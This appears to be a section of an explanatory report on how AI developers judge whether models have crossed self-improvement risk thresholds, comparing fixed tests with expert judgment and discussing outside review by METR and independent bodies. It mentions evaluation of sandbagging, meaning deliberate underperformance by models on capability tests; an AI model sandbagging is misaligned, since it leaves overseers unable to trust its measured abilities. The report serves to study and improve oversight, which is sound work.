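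### Expert judgment or fixed rules

If a threshold is a fixed rule, such as a required score on a named test, everyone knows in advance what would count as crossing it, and a company can't easily reinterpret it after seeing an inconvenient result. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues for more concrete thresholds that companies commit to beforehand. It objects that OpenAI never defines what safeguards would meet its Critical standard, or how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from existing systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks.

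In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because predefined tests can miss new risks or raise an alarm too soon. Its models have since saturated its research tests, which supports this decision. Under a policy tied to those tests, Anthropic would have concluded that the models had crossed the threshold while its staff could still see that the models couldn't do the staff's jobs.

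Experts can also use evidence that no test produces. METR based its agreement with the February report partly on what people had managed to do with Opus 4.6 in public use, and it drew its autumn conclusions from a combination of interviews, records and benchmark trends. There is no formula for weighing these kinds of evidence against each other. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some "subjective analysis", and it may use information about how much AI has sped up its own research.

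Others can't repeat a judgment the way they can repeat a test. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company also conceded in its share-sale filing that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, and might not in future.

Companies also have a large financial interest in concluding that they can safely continue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's original filing as presenting self-improving AI as the company's core business plan, with a warning that it would lose to rivals if it didn't succeed. A company in that position has this incentive even if everyone involved is honest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that a policy built on flexible arguments, which the company can rewrite at any time, depends on trust.

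Fixed rules would reduce this problem less than they seem to, because companies can rewrite those too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, though people often thought they were binding. The research threshold has changed several times for ordinary reasons. Anthropic split it into two levels in March 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026, when the standard became two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. In April, it clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It changed the definition again in July and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rule fixed in 2024 would probably have measured the wrong thing.

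Companies could make judgments easier to check without replacing them with a single score. Before testing a model, they could write down which results would change their minds. Experts could give their probabilities separately, before discussing them with anyone, and the company could publish the full range. In the February survey, this would have preserved the five answers that Anthropic followed up on.

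### Who should decide

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their view of the redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

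Anthropic must get outside review only if the report covers a model that it has concluded is over the research threshold, and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A company that wrongly concludes its model is below the threshold therefore avoids mandatory review when an outside opinion would be most useful. Requiring review whenever the estimate comes within some distance of the threshold would fix this. METR's work on the February and August reports went beyond what the policy required.

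Outside review is less developed elsewhere. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the policy of that name, finds that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

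Evaluators also need independence from the companies they assess. Scripps News reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Companies do, however, give it access to their models and let it use them for free. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, nor did it redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. Even so, an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation may worry about losing access if its findings are too critical.

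Sam McCandlish of Anthropic supports having evaluators work inside companies, arguing in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that more access gives them a clearer picture. Continuous access would also shorten the delay between a change in the pace of research and an outside assessment of it. But under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, which an evaluator can publicly dispute but not change.

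The stronger proposal is to let outsiders decide. *OpenAI's red line* calls for independent bodies to determine whether a company has crossed a threshold. Similarly, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would have third parties, possibly under national regulation, decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. Such a body would face the same wide intervals and would still have to use judgment, but it wouldn't profit from a particular answer. It would need the legal power to obtain evidence, since a company could otherwise withhold the most important data. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress could start by subpoenaing METR's unredacted report.
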